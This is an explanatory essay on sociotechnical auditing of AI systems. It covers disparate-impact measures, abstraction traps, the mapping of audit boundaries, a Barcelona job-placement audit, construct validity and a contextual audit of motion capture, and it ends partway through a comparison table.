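# Sociotechnical auditing of AI systems and the case for standards that depend on context

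## What an AI audit is and what the word "sociotechnical" adds

An AI audit compares how an AI system behaves with how it should behave, in order to hold someone accountable. The auditor gives the system inputs and compares its outputs with the nominal outputs, meaning what the system should produce for those inputs according to the auditor's criterion. *Context and Symmetry in Auditing* (Harvey, Moss and colleagues, 2026) describes this comparison as the core of the standard approach. In a well-known case from 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru ran photographs of faces through software that classified people by gender and found that it was significantly more accurate on lighter-skinned men than on darker-skinned women.

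A sociotechnical audit examines an AI system together with the people, organisations and routines that supply its inputs and act on its outputs. An auditor of a hospital's warning system, for instance, would check whether the warnings are correct, whether nurses read them and what the nurses do next.

Auditing is much older than AI. Mökander's *Auditing of AI* (2023) traces current methods to accounting, safety engineering and social science. In Britain, the Joint Stock Companies Act of 1844 required company directors to give investors audited accounts. Safety auditors check whether a business follows its own policies and the law. Their experience is relevant to AI because most accidents in engineered systems come from flawed requirements or handling errors, and few from broken parts. Social scientists contributed the field experiment. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) answered job advertisements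 with fictitious résumés and found that those with white-sounding names were 50% more likely to get a callback than similar ones with Black-sounding names.

### Audits, evaluations and assessments

An evaluation measures a system's performance or impact. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) treats evaluation as one possible part of an audit, which may also cover documents and the way an organisation governs its work. The distinction is not sharp, since evaluators also judge their results against some notion of "safe enough", but an audit adds independence and accountability. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026), a paper on audits of forensic DNA software, follows Abeba Birhane and colleagues in defining an audit as an independent assessment of an identified target against stated expectations, "with the implicit or explicit objective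 of accountability". A test that a developer runs to decide what to fix next is an evaluation, but the same test becomes an audit when an independent team runs it to establish whether the developer kept a promise.

*Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) describes an impact assessment as a largely qualitative study of how a system affects people in the setting where it operates. Such an assessment does not need nominal outputs. For example, analysts can list the harms that a benefits algorithm could do to claimants before anyone has defined a correct decision.

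A conformity assessment is a legal check that a product meets its requirements before sale or use. The European Union's AI Act requires one for the systems it classes as high-risk. In some cases the provider (the organisation that supplies the system) does the assessment itself, and in others a notified body does it. A notified body is an organisation that an EU state has designated to carry out third-party assessments. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) counts the work of notified bodies as a form of external audit.

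External auditors may be audit firms, researchers or civil society groups. Internal auditors work for the organisation whose system they examine. They see more and can act before release, but they rarely publish their findings, which outsiders tend not to regard as independent. Verma and colleagues note that when an external audit begins only after release, harm may spread before anyone corrects the fault.

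Audits also differ in what they examine. Mökander calls an audit narrow when it probes a system's outputs for different inputs, and broad when it examines the governance of the organisations behind the system, including how they assemble training data, test their products and monitor them afterwards. Buolamwini and Gebru's audit was narrow. Outsiders can often conduct a narrow audit without the provider's permission, but it seldom reveals why a system makes errors. A broad audit can uncover the cause, but usually needs the provider's cooperation. Mökander argues for combining the two. Even a broad audit may not be sociotechnical, because an auditor can inspect a provider's entire quality system without meeting the people who use the product.

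An audit criterion is the rule, threshold or norm against which the auditor judges the system, such as "no group's error rate may exceed 5%". It may come from law, company policy or a technical benchmark. An audit standard is a written statement of how to carry out the audit, including which data to use, whom to interview and what to publish. It might, for example, require auditors to test on records from the past year. Disputes about "AI standards" often confuse the two. Mökander points out that without widely used audit standards, it is hard to verify a claim that someone has audited a system. But an auditor who faithfully follows a poor standard can lend credibility to a system that does not work.

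### Three measures and the four-fifths benchmark

Many audit criteria are arithmetical. Suppose a screening program sorts 200 job applicants, 100 from each of two groups, and the auditor somehow knows which applicants suit the job.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Suited and selected (true positives) | 40 | 30 |
| Suited but rejected (false negatives) | 10 | 20 |
| Unsuited but selected (false positives) | 10 | 15 |
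| Unsuited and rejected (true negatives) | 40 | 35 |
| Sensitivity | 40/50 = 80% | 30/50 = 60% |
| False positive rate | 10/50 = 20% | 15/50 = 30% |
| Selection rate | 50/100 = 50% | 45/100 = 45% |

The formulas are:

- Sensitivity = true positives ÷ (true positives + false negatives)
- False positive rate = false positives ÷ (false positives + true negatives)
- Disparate impact ratio = one group's selection rate ÷ the reference group's selection rate

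Sensitivity is the share of suited applicants whom the program lets through; in medicine it is the share of sick patients whom a test detects. The false positive rate is the share of unsuited applicants whom the program lets through. With group A as the reference, the disparate impact ratio is 45% ÷ 50%, or 0.90.

The usual benchmark for that ratio is four-fifths, or 0.80. It comes from the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures*, which the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the Civil Service Commission and the Departments of Justice and Labor adopted jointly in 1978 so that the federal government would have one position on discriminatory hiring. Enforcement agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is below four-fifths of the rate for the group with the highest rate (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024).

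The invented program passes, at 0.90, although it overlooks twice as many suited people in group B as in group A. If it instead made errors at the same rates for both groups, but only 20 of group B's 100 applicants were suited, it would select 32 of the 100 and fail, at 0.64. Whether a program passes can therefore depend on which measure the auditor chooses. An auditor can compute selection rates from the program's decisions alone, but computing sensitivity and the false positive rate requires knowing who was really suited, which hardly anyone in hiring does.

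The benchmark's official standing in the United States is now in doubt. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that a proposal to rescind the guidelines had gone to the White House for review. TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule* reported that the commission voted 2–1 for rescission on 8 December 2026, but that Title VII, the federal statute on employment discrimination, still imposes liability for disparate impact. Practitioners had long used the figure as a rule of thumb beyond its legal setting.

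### From coal mines to courtrooms

The table doesn't show what recruiters do with the program's selections. They may follow them, overrule them more often for some applicants than for others, or ignore them. The word "sociotechnical" refers to the view that how people use a program's output is part of the system.

The word "sociotechnical" comes from studies of mechanised coal mining in the 1950s by researchers at the Tavistock Institute in London, which Chen and Metcalf describe in *A Sociotechnical Approach to AI Policy*. Miners had worked in small, stable teams, each responsible for its own tunnel and paid by the weight of coal it brought out. New machinery should have raised output per worker, but it needed many men at once and broke up the teams. Discontent and slowdowns cancelled out the gains. The researchers concluded that neither the machines nor the miners' social life alone explained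 the failure, and that the mine had to treat the two as a single "socio-technical system".

The term has since become vague. Chen and Metcalf complain that policy documents often leave it undefined, and that some technologists use it to dismiss whatever seems too hard for engineers. They want it to keep a narrower meaning, as an empirical method for explaining a technology's results. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, go further and apply the term "AI system" only to the whole deployed arrangement, including data pipelines, procurement and staff incentives.

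*Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) applied this thinking to machine learning. Computer scientists routinely use abstraction, which means describing a program by its inputs and outputs and leaving out the rest. The paper identifies five "abstraction traps" that people fall into when they try to make a system fair this way.

The framing trap is a failure to model the whole system in which fairness has to hold. For example, a court may buy a risk score with a guarantee that racial disparity stays below some limit at given thresholds. If judges follow the score only some of the time, or depart from it more often for some defendants than for others, the guarantee no longer holds for their decisions.

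The formalism trap is the mistake of treating a formula as the full meaning of a social concept. An auditor makes this mistake with the four-fifths benchmark by checking only whether the ratio falls below 0.80. In US discrimination law, a low ratio is just the first step. The employer may answer that the selection test was job-related and a business necessity, and the applicant may then show that the employer refused an equally effective and less discriminatory alternative.

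The ripple effect trap is overlooking how a new technology changes the place where people start using it. When two similar hospitals introduced CT scanners, the machines became part of an existing struggle between radiologists and technicians over who could run them and interpret the results.

The solutionism trap is the failure to consider that the best remedy may involve no technology. For example, courts use risk scores to predict which defendants will miss their hearings. If defendants miss them mainly because they can't afford the trip, paying their bus fare may do more good than improving the prediction.

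### The portability trap

The remaining trap is assuming that a tool that is sound in one setting will be sound in another. This assumption is ingrained in programming, where reusable code is considered better. Machine learning reinforces it because practitioners group problems by mathematical form. They see predicting a loan default, a bad hire or a new offence as binary classification, and assume the same algorithm will work for all three.

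A false positive from a résumé screener costs the employer a little time on an interview, while one in criminal justice can keep a person locked up. The balance of errors that suits the employer would therefore be wrong for the court, even if the program performed identically in both settings. Selbst and colleagues add that techniques for adapting a model to new data do not solve this problem, because they represent a change of context only as a change in the statistics of inputs and labels.

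Older technologies have failed in the same way. French engineers designed light bulbs and generators for a development project without considering how West African villages would share a generator or pay for its electricity, and the equipment failed. Kroll and colleagues discuss another case, Boeing's 737 MAX-8. Boeing argued to regulators that a new subsystem needed little further proof because it had performed well in a military tanker aircraft. But the MAX-8 version differed in important ways that nobody explained to the pilots, and a series of fatal accidents followed.

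The dispute over audit standards grows from this trap, because an audit standard is itself a tool that people reuse in different settings. A general standard, written for AI in every field, rests on the assumption that the same test means much the same thing in a hospital and in a recruitment agency. Advocates of sector standards, each written for one field of use, doubt that assumption. Selbst and colleagues give them a strong but incomplete argument, since their paper is a conceptual one about tools for making algorithms fair and doesn't measure how well audit methods transfer between settings. They also observe that tools may transfer badly between courts in different jurisdictions, which, if true of audits, would count against a single standard for criminal justice as well. Procedures, such as interviewing users and reporting errors by group, may transfer better than thresholds. The narrowest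 approach is the "contextual audit" of Harvey and colleagues, which covers one chosen use of a system at a time.

### What evaluators measure in practice

Weidinger and colleagues divide evaluation into three levels that include different amounts of context, using misinformation as an example. At the level of capability, evaluators test whether a system tends to produce false statements. At the level of human interaction, they study whether people believe those statements, which may depend on who is reading and whether the application labels its content as synthetic. At the level of systemic impact, they study wider effects, such as a loss of trust in shared media, which depend partly on whether a society has working institutions for checking facts. Evaluators can work at all three levels at once. Weidinger and colleagues also call for more standardised evaluation because ad hoc tests are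 hard to compare, so a sociotechnical approach does not by itself require a separate standard for every field.

A survey of the generative AI evaluations known to its researchers in October 2023 found that most were at the level of capability. Rismani and colleagues found a similar imbalance in a larger body of work. They collected 791 measures of ethical qualities such as fairness, privacy and trust from 257 computing papers, and recorded which part of the system each one assessed. Some measures covered several parts, so the shares for each part add up to more than 100%.

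| Part of the system | Share of the 791 measures |
|---|---|
| Model | 57.3% |
| Output | 42.6% |
| Interaction between user and output | 25.4% |
| Data or input | 16.2% |

The imbalance is greatest for fairness, where 87.5% of the measures assess the model or its output. Nearly all measures of trust concern the user. Only 26.9% of the 791 measures came with an explicit criterion, and few of the papers that gave one discussed where the threshold should lie. The reviewers don't find this surprising, because acceptable limits depend on the field, the users and the tolerance for risk.

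These counts cover measures that researchers proposed, mostly between 2017 and 2023, and working auditors may choose different ones. But researchers are still concerned with the gap. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, aims to measure what an evaluation of the model alone would miss. Rismani and colleagues found no case anywhere in their collection in which someone had traced a measurement of a single component to a harm that users later experienced.

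## Drawing the boundary of the system under audit

Before an auditor can trace a harm to one component, someone has to set the boundary of the audit by deciding which components to include. A résumé screener works on job descriptions that employers wrote and applications that people chose to send, and a recruiter acts on its ranking. Which of these the auditor should examine depends on the question. If applicants complain that the program misreads foreign diplomas, the auditor can focus on the program. If they complain that the company never hires anyone over 50, the auditor also has to look at the advertisements, the recruiters and the interviews.

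### Mapping the decisions

An auditor can choose the boundary by listing the decisions from the first input to the final effect on a person, and marking who or what makes each one. The auditor then notes what evidence each decision leaves, if any, such as a log or a form, and looks for points where harm could occur unnoticed. Influential decisions that leave no record deserve the most attention, because later tests of the data can't reveal what happened.

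*Fairness Hazard Analysis for Socio-Technical Processes* (Broccia, Lelii and colleagues, 2026) turns these steps into a procedure borrowed from safety engineering. Analysts and staff draw the process and examine each step for a "fairness hazard", a condition that could lead to unfair treatment. They rate each hazard by impact and likelihood. A hazard of moderate impact built into the rules of the process counts as high risk, while one of critical impact that would arise only in exceptional circumstances counts as medium risk. The analysts attach a remedy to each hazard, such as a second reviewer. They also record which distinctions between people they consider justified, so that others can challenge those judgments.

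Three analysts first tried the method on an invented hiring process, in which a program ranks applicants and a recruiter may overrule it. They found eight hazards, some in the data and others involving the recruiter, who might trust the ranking too much or judge by stereotype. Two researchers then applied the method to real recruitment at a machinery company and a public higher-education institution, reconstructing each process from discussions with staff. They found hazards in up to 27% of the elements of a process. The staff considered the hazards relevant but warned that local circumstances might hinder some remedies. The ratings still depend on judgement, and a participant in an early trial asked how analysts could detect biases they don't know about.

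A map of the system that starts with the applicants can miss disparities in who applies. Galdon Clavell, Aumaitre and Calders, in *How a socio-technical approach to AI auditing can change how we understand*, imagine an employer who hires 50 of 100 male applicants and one of two female applicants. The disparate impact ratio is 50% ÷ 50%, or 1.0, which indicates equal selection rates even though hardly any women applied. They therefore compare three sets of data: the data that trained the model, the data from its daily use, and population statistics for the place where it operates.

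*A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) distinguishes three boundaries, which auditors can combine. The narrowest covers the links between the parts of one system. In a hospital, for example, an auditor might check whether patient records reach a diagnostic model in the right format. A wider boundary includes the setting, such as how doctors use the model's advice. The widest covers several AI systems, as when a commercial language model summarises records for a separate model that predicts clinical risk.

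### An early framework for internal audits

Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020) set out an early form of this mapping in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*. Most of them worked at Google, and they wrote for internal auditors who examine a product before launch. Their framework has five stages, each of which produces documents for the final report.

| Stage | What the auditors do | Main documents |
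|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Establish the product's purpose and the principles it should meet | Ethical review, social impact assessment |
| Mapping | Identify and interview the people involved, and begin a list of possible failures | Stakeholder map, system map, interview findings |
| Artifact collection | Gather the records of how the product came about | Checklist, datasheets, model cards |
| Testing | Try to make the system fail, starting with the most serious risks | Test results, risk chart |
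| Reflection | Compare the results with the principles and plan remedies | Mitigation plan, design history file, summary report |

A datasheet describes a dataset, including how its makers collected it. A model card describes a model's performance and intended uses. The list of possible failures comes from aerospace and medical devices, where engineers ask how each part could fail, what would follow and how likely that is. The design history file, also from medical devices, collects the documents from every stage so that a later reader can reconstruct who decided what.

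Raji and colleagues illustrate the stages with two invented clients of a consultancy. One wants a photo booth that takes a picture when it detects a smile. The list of possible failures includes excluding autistic customers and people from cultures with other norms about smiling. The datasheet shows that 77.8% of the faces in the training data belong to people aged 45 or under. The auditors could approve the product after changes, such as more varied training data and a screen asking for permission. The other client wants a tool to screen reports of child abuse. A false positive may separate a family and a false negative may leave a child in danger, so the auditors might stall or cancel the project.

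Both cases are hypothetical, so they show how the documents fit together but not whether the procedure catches real harms. Raji and colleagues also do not specify how close a classifier's performance must be across groups. Their map mainly follows the developer's work. They ask auditors to anticipate how users will understand and misuse the product, but there is no actual use to observe before launch.

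Wu wants to extend the boundary further back, into developers' daily work. From October to December 2023, Wu observed an AI lab while working as a paid intern for the foundation that ran it. The lab was building a system to summarise diplomatic conferences. Its developers asked an experienced reporter what made a summary useful. She said she needed to know what was new compared with earlier years, and the lab began research on that comparison. The documents that auditors read after release tend to leave out such conversations and the options that developers rejected. Wu therefore proposes that ethnographers keep a running record inside labs, a method that still needs testing.

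### Seven stages at Barcelona Activa

Barcelona Activa, the city council's economic development agency, runs a job-placement service that matches registered job seekers with vacancies. Its analysts look for candidates on TalentClue, a commercial platform. In *Applied and Filtered* (August 2026), Gemma Galdón-Clavell divided the service into seven stages.

| Stage | Who or what decides | What is missing from view |
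|---|---|---|
| 1. An employer sends a vacancy | Employer | Any documented check of its requirements |
| 2. An analyst takes charge of it | Analyst | Any comparison between analysts |
| 3. The analyst chooses filters and keywords | Analyst | The keywords |
| 4. The platform searches its database | Platform | The matching logic and the analyst's use of filters |
| 5. The platform returns profiles | Platform | The people it left out |
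| 6. The analyst draws up a shortlist | Analyst | The reasons for including or rejecting anyone |
| 7. The employer interviews and hires | Employer | Systematic data on the outcome |

The map was informative even before any statistical analysis. For instance, it showed that analysts can filter candidates by sex and age at stage 4, and that the agency keeps no record of when they do. The vendor keeps the matching logic secret, so neither the agency nor the auditor could inspect it.

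The data consist of about 497,000 entries from September 2017 to September 2022, each pairing a candidate with a vacancy. Overall, women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. If everyone else in both groups was a man, women's hiring rate was about 0.93 times men's, well above the four-fifths benchmark. An audit of overall selection rates alone would therefore have found nothing wrong. Galdón-Clavell characterises the audits that New York City's hiring law requires as audits of this kind.

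The shortlists were less even:

| Type of vacancy | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary under €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.010 |
| Salary €15,000–24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.786 |
| Salary over €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | about 0.83 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.032 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.758 |

With men as the reference group, the ratio is 7.43 ÷ 9.45 = 0.786 for mid-salary jobs and 9.00 ÷ 11.87 = 0.758 for full-time jobs. Both are below the 0.80 threshold, but the mid-salary ratio would have reached it if the women's rate had been 7.56%, or about one more shortlisting for every 770 entries. The ratio for high-salary jobs meets the threshold, although that difference is also statistically significant. The pattern across job categories is better evidence than whether any one ratio falls below 0.80. Women were at a disadvantage in better-paid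 and full-time work, but not in low-paid and part-time work.

Other comparisons gave similar results. The vacancies matched to women had an average minimum salary of €16,492, against €17,639 for men, and a gap remained in 15 of 20 sectors. In real estate and architecture, women were 27.0% of the matched candidates but 14.6% of the shortlist. In healthcare, however, their share rose from matching to shortlisting.

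People aged 55 and over were entirely missing from the data, although they make up 15.6% of Barcelona's active labour force. No ratio could have revealed this, because auditors can calculate a ratio only for a group that appears in the data. Older people may not have registered, searches and employers' requirements may have excluded them, or someone may have cut off the dataset at a certain age. Galdón-Clavell treats even the last possibility as a finding, since nobody can audit the treatment of people whom the records omit.

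### What the Barcelona data cannot settle

The records contain no information on candidates' qualifications, skills or experience. A ratio of 0.758 could arise without any bias in the shortlisting if the men matched to full-time jobs had more relevant experience, and it would understate the bias if the women had more. Galdón-Clavell rules out the possibility that women chose different vacancies, on the grounds that analysts do the matching. But the data cannot separate the effects of the candidate pool, the platform and the analysts, so the ratios show unequal outcomes without identifying their cause.

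The audit uses a chi-square test of significance, which assumes independent observations, but one person can appear in many entries. When that happens, the test may make the results look more certain than they are.

The figures for small groups are even less reliable. Analysts shortlisted non-binary candidates in 3.51% of entries, compared with 11.89% for men, but the 3.51% represents only ten shortlistings out of 285 entries. Some of the published counts are also inconsistent. The audit reports that 24% of records lack gender information, but it counts more than 240,000 entries each for men and women, which would leave only about 3% without it. It also reports that 0.077% of the 242 people in the non-EU group reached employers, but even one person would be 0.4%. These discrepancies do not invalidate the main ratios, but they should be resolved before anyone relies on the subgroup figures.

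Even the finding of equal hiring is uncertain, because the agency doesn't systematically learn whom employers choose and its count of hires may be incomplete. The conditions of the audit's funding, from an EU research project, also limited it to bias and fairness. It excluded privacy and governance, although the initial mapping had flagged both as risks.

### One-off and continuous audits

The result also depended on the year audited. The gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates fell from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to less than 1.3 points in 2022, although the auditors identified no retraining of the model or deliberate correction in between.

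Shortlisting became rarer for everyone over the same period, falling from about 18% of entries to about 9%. If both rates had halved, the gap would have halved too, to about 3.3 points. The gap shrank by more, so the ratio between the rates also moved closer to 1. Analysts may have become fairer, or the mix of candidates and vacancies may have changed. The starting point is also uncertain, because the data for 2017 begin in September.

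Galdón-Clavell concludes that deployers, the organisations that use AI systems, should monitor fairness continuously. They could then notice a growing disparity in time to act, and independent auditors would later have a series of measurements to examine. The EU's AI Act already requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after sale. But deployers generate the data on searches and shortlists, so a provider may be unable to do this alone.

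Monitoring in Barcelona would have tracked the shortlisting gap but could not have explained it, because analysts' keywords were not recorded. A deployer that monitors itself is also not independent, and its measurements are evaluations rather than audits in the sense used here. Galdón-Clavell accepts this and proposes monitoring in addition to periodic independent audits.

She also has a commercial interest in the proposal. A Mozilla profile describes her as founder and chief executive of Eticas.ai, a venture-backed company whose software automates impact analysis and monitoring. This is a good reason for others to repeat the analysis, but the argument from the yearly figures doesn't depend on who makes it. A deployer could also calculate those figures without buying anything.

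### Many proposals, few formal audits

Few published audits of working systems are this broad. Davis and colleagues screened 4,259 documents, gathered in late 2024, for audits that looked beyond the model to the connections between components, systems and their surroundings. They kept 58, of which 38 (65.5%) proposed or outlined an approach instead of applying an existing one. Some were narrower than their stated aims. One paper was meant to audit melanoma-detection systems but measured only the models' performance.

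The reviewers then checked the 58 documents against three conditions that formal audits meet in aviation. An independent outsider conducts the audit, the process follows a recognised standard or certification scheme, and the evidence comes from tests of the whole system when the fault could arise at that level. The documents met the last condition because the reviewers had selected them for it, but most failed the other two. Nearly 75% used an internal approach, and fewer than 5% (at most two documents) referred to an established standard or certification. Davis and colleagues conclude that this work resembles evaluation more than formal auditing.

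The Barcelona audit does better because it used an outside auditor and drew evidence from the whole process. But it follows Eticas's own method, so it too lacks a recognised standard. The review may understate what happens in practice, since its searches of academic databases would miss many audits by companies and community groups.

### Cost and blame

A wide boundary makes an audit more expensive because interviews and observation take skilled people a long time. Wu concedes that ethnographic records are harder to scale than benchmarks and depend on a lab's willingness to admit an outsider. Raji and colleagues describe auditing as "necessarily boring, slow, meticulous and methodical". If every audit had to cover everything from the job advertisement to the interview, small organisations might have no audits at all.

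The usual reply is to match the effort to the stakes. Raji and colleagues allow for a lighter version of their framework, and Wu recommends ethnography mainly for fields that are new, fast-moving or high-stakes. Mapping can also save work later. In the two organisations that Broccia and colleagues studied, at least 73% of the process elements showed no hazard, so closer analysis could focus on the rest. Much of the Barcelona audit used records that the agency already held. These replies are convincing for mapping, but weaker for the evidence that a map shows to be missing, because someone must then pay to collect it.

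The other complaint is that a wide boundary spreads responsibility among so many parties that none is held accountable. In Barcelona, the employer can blame the analyst, the analyst can blame the platform, and the vendor can blame the employer's requirements. Responsibility for the audit can also become unclear. Davis and colleagues found that 65.5% of their documents described joint audits, with an average of three auditor roles in each, and that it was unclear who led the work and was accountable for the outcome.

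Raji and colleagues address this with the stakeholder map, which records each person's contribution so that later inquiries know whom to ask. A map of decisions also lets an auditor assign responsibility for a step when nobody can assign it for the result. Nobody can tell from the Barcelona data who caused the ratio of 0.758, but the agency is plainly responsible for failing to log its analysts' keywords and could start logging them at once. This helps a regulator or a manager more than a rejected candidate, who may need to prove why she missed the shortlist. A narrower audit would not give her that proof either, because it would test only one possible cause.

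Blurred responsibility among auditors is easier to fix, because one named person can lead the audit and sign a statement of what it left out. Davis and colleagues discuss an audit of the hiring platform Pymetrics in which the auditors examined only one product and considered it just as important to be clear about what they were not auditing.

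## Deciding what counts as correct when the truth is disputed

An auditor who has drawn the boundary still needs nominal outputs, which are the right outputs to compare the system's outputs against. Sometimes these are easy to get. To check software that reads number plates, an auditor can photograph some cars and read the plates. Those readings are a ground truth, meaning measurements of the world that the auditor accepts as correct.

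Often there is no single correct answer. Lenders, regulators and borrowers may disagree about what makes a person creditworthy, and examining the borrower would not settle the question. Sometimes a correct answer exists but can't be measured directly, such as the length of a bone in a living arm. In other cases the records contain only a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of the one that matters. Hospitals may have better records of what patients cost than of how ill they are, and welfare agencies know of fraud mainly where they have looked for it. An auditor who accepts such records as the truth will approve a system that reproduces their errors.

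### Validity, reliability and parity

Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, approach this problem with tools from the social sciences. They use "construct" to mean an abstraction, such as a teacher's effectiveness, that people can't observe directly and have to infer from things they can observe. Every such inference involves assumptions. Even measuring height requires someone to decide whether hair and shoes count, and for a wheelchair user sitting height may matter more than standing height. Each reading is the true height plus an error. If the errors are random, the average of many readings approaches the true height. Averaging doesn't correct the errors in heights taken from dating websites, where both sexes exaggerate but men do so more often and by more.

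A measurement is valid to the extent that it captures what it is meant to measure. It is reliable if similar inputs give similar results, for instance when someone repeats the measurement a week later. Parity means that different groups receive similar outputs. A bathroom scale that adds 2 kg to everyone's weight is reliable and treats men and women alike, but its readings are wrong.

Auditors who lack a ground truth often test for reliability or parity, because neither test requires one. Sloane, Moss and Chowdhury (2022), in *A Silicon Valley love triangle*, describe a reliability test for hiring software that predicts personality. Vendors of these tools assume that personality changes little over time, so a candidate's score should not change when the same résumé is in a different file format. An outsider can check this without knowing anyone's real personality. Failing the test is a serious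 problem, but a tool could pass and still measure nothing useful.

The remedy for a flawed measure also depends on the flaw. *Undesirable Biases in NLP* (2022) suggests that when a measure is unreliable, the idea behind it may be sound and only the instrument may need work. A measure that is reliable but invalid may turn out to be a good measure of something else.

Jacobs and Wallach divide construct validity into seven aspects and treat it as a matter of degree. Most of their examples below concern scores given to American teachers based on their pupils' test results.

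| Aspect | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Do the results look plausible? | An experienced teacher scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next |
| Content | Do they cover the whole construct and nothing else? | Test results reflect only part of what a teacher does |
| Convergent | Do they agree with sound measures of the same construct? | A teacher scored badly despite excellent reviews from her principal, colleagues and pupils' parents |
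| Discriminant | Do they pick up some other construct? | A measure of social position that matched gender perfectly would be suspect |
| Predictive | Do they predict related facts that went into no part of the calculation? | Measured height should partly predict weight |
| Hypothesis | Do they support what researchers expect of the construct? | A measure of social position should be related to health |
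| Consequential | What happens when people use them? | Schools taught to the test, and some teachers lost their jobs |

Convergent validity, the agreement between different measures of the same thing, is easy to misjudge because the measures can share a flaw. COMPAS, an American program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, counts a new arrest as a new offence, even though police arrest some innocent people and miss many offenders. Its scores would probably agree with those of other programs that rely on arrests, but they would all share this flaw.

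Parity doesn't avoid disputes about truth either, because people also disagree about what fairness requires. Suppose the invented screening program selects 80% of suited applicants and 20% of unsuited ones in both groups. If 50 of group A's 100 applicants are suited, it selects 40 suited and 10 unsuited people, so 80% of those selected are suited. If only 20 of group B's 100 applicants are suited, it selects 16 suited and 16 unsuited people, so 50% are suited. The error rates are equal, but a selected applicant from group A is more likely to be suited than one from group B.

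In the dispute over COMPAS, journalists at ProPublica showed that the system wrongly scored Black defendants as high risk more often than white defendants. The vendor replied that among defendants with a high score, Black and white people were equally likely to reoffend. When the groups' reoffending rates differ, such a system can't be fair in both senses. Jacobs and Wallach conclude that choosing between them is a value judgment, and that the mathematics tends to obscure this from the people affected by the choice.

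### The contextual audit and its matrix

Harvey and colleagues designed the contextual audit for systems that measure people. The auditor begins by choosing one use of the system, since no audit could cover every output it might produce. The next step is to study that use by observing and interviewing the people who operate the system, and by reading its documentation and history. Only then does the auditor design the tests, with inputs produced the way those people produce them. Before testing, the auditor answers five questions, which make up the auditing matrix:

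1. What does the system capture, and what does it infer?
2. How does it turn these things into data?
3. How do people establish ground truth, now and in the past?
4. What assumptions does that ground truth contain?
5. What harm could those assumptions do in this use?

The matrix began as a tool for examining hiring software. Sloane, Moss and Chowdhury asked auditors to record a product's name, the stage of hiring at which it operates, its goal, data, function and assumptions, and its "epistemological roots", meaning where those assumptions came from. They used public information to fill in the matrix for four commercial products. Pymetrics, for example, scores applicants on how they play games, on the assumption that this predicts success at work. The researchers trace that assumption to the eugenicists' idea that ability is innate and that tests can reveal it.

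The last two entries are meant to catch errors that a parity test would miss. Suppose a program is said to judge trustworthiness from facial expressions in a video interview. An auditor could find that it gives men and women equal scores without asking whether faces reveal trustworthiness. A disreputable history is a reason to test an assumption, but the assumption may still be correct. Sloane and colleagues want auditors to examine an assumption's history and also test it, and they call their matrix a proposal whose effectiveness still needs study.

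*Making Bodies* (Sloane, Jacobs and Moss, 2025) adapted the matrix for developers of motion capture, the technology that records how bodies move. It added an entry on validation, which covers how developers check a new system against older ones. The 2026 version gives this subject more weight, as two of its five questions are about ground truth.

### Symmetry

Harvey and colleagues propose that auditors treat two measurements symmetrically when they disagree. The auditor doubts both equally, assumes each in turn is correct, and asks what would follow. The usual procedure is to treat one as the truth and count the difference as the other's error.

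Harvey and colleagues take the idea from the sociology of science, where David Bloor set it out in *Knowledge and Social Imagery* (second edition 1991). Bloor wanted sociologists to explain true and false beliefs in the same way. A historian might attribute chemists' old belief in phlogiston, a substance that burning supposedly released, to their training and loyalties. The same historian should then look for similar causes of the belief in oxygen, not just say that oxygen exists. The borrowing is loose, because Bloor's principle concerns why people believe things, whereas an auditor wants to know whether an instrument works. Harvey and colleagues want auditors to examine how each measurement came to be trusted, though they don't deny that one may be better.

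Motion capture shows why it might be worthwhile to trace where reference data came from. Its software needs the size and mass of body parts, which nobody can measure fully in a living person. *The Cadaver in the Machine* (Harvey, Sandhaus and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 278 papers to find the source of these figures. One influential source was a study for the US Air Force, in which a researcher dismembered the bodies of eight older white men to help design cockpits. Later researchers checked their formulas against his data, and some current systems still use that data.

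Newer systems gain acceptance through similar comparisons. Of the validation studies since 2000, 97% compared a new system with an existing one, and 62% called the existing one a "gold standard". In 2005, for instance, researchers found that a pressure-sensitive walkway agreed well, but not perfectly, with a leading camera system. Twelve years later, another team used the walkway as the gold standard for testing shoe insoles. Only 12% of the studies checked whether accuracy differed between groups of people, and two of those compared body types and weights.

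### The motion-capture audit

Harvey and colleagues tried out their method at a New York University studio that makes creative work for companies, museums and artists. There, 24 infrared cameras surround a stage and track reflective markers on a performer's suit. Software then uses a body model, a mathematical description of a typical body, to infer the skeleton's position.

The auditors spent a day in training with the studio's staff in the summer of 2023, then two weeks running experiments there. They found that the staff were careful with the cameras and markers but never checked the measurements with another instrument. The staff trusted the system unless something looked "wonky", such as a stretched neck or a twisted limb. This practice assumes that correct calibration and marker placement produce correct measurements for any body.

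The auditors had no true bone lengths, so they chose a tape measure for comparison. They filled in the matrix for both instruments, following the principle of symmetry.

| | Motion capture | Tape measure |
|---|---|---|
| Captures and infers | Markers on the body; position and motion of the skeleton | Distances between points on the body; size of body segments |
| Turns these into data | Cameras locate the markers and a body model infers the skeleton | A person finds the points and stretches a tape between them |
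| History of its ground truth | Dead bodies and pins in living bone, then agreement with older systems | Points that anthropologists chose to study human variation, later used in policing and eugenics |
| Assumptions | Bodies have standard landmarks and a standard amount of soft tissue | The landmarks are equally easy to find on every body |
| Possible harm | Games and films misrepresent people who are not male or thin | Poorer measurements of people far from the average |

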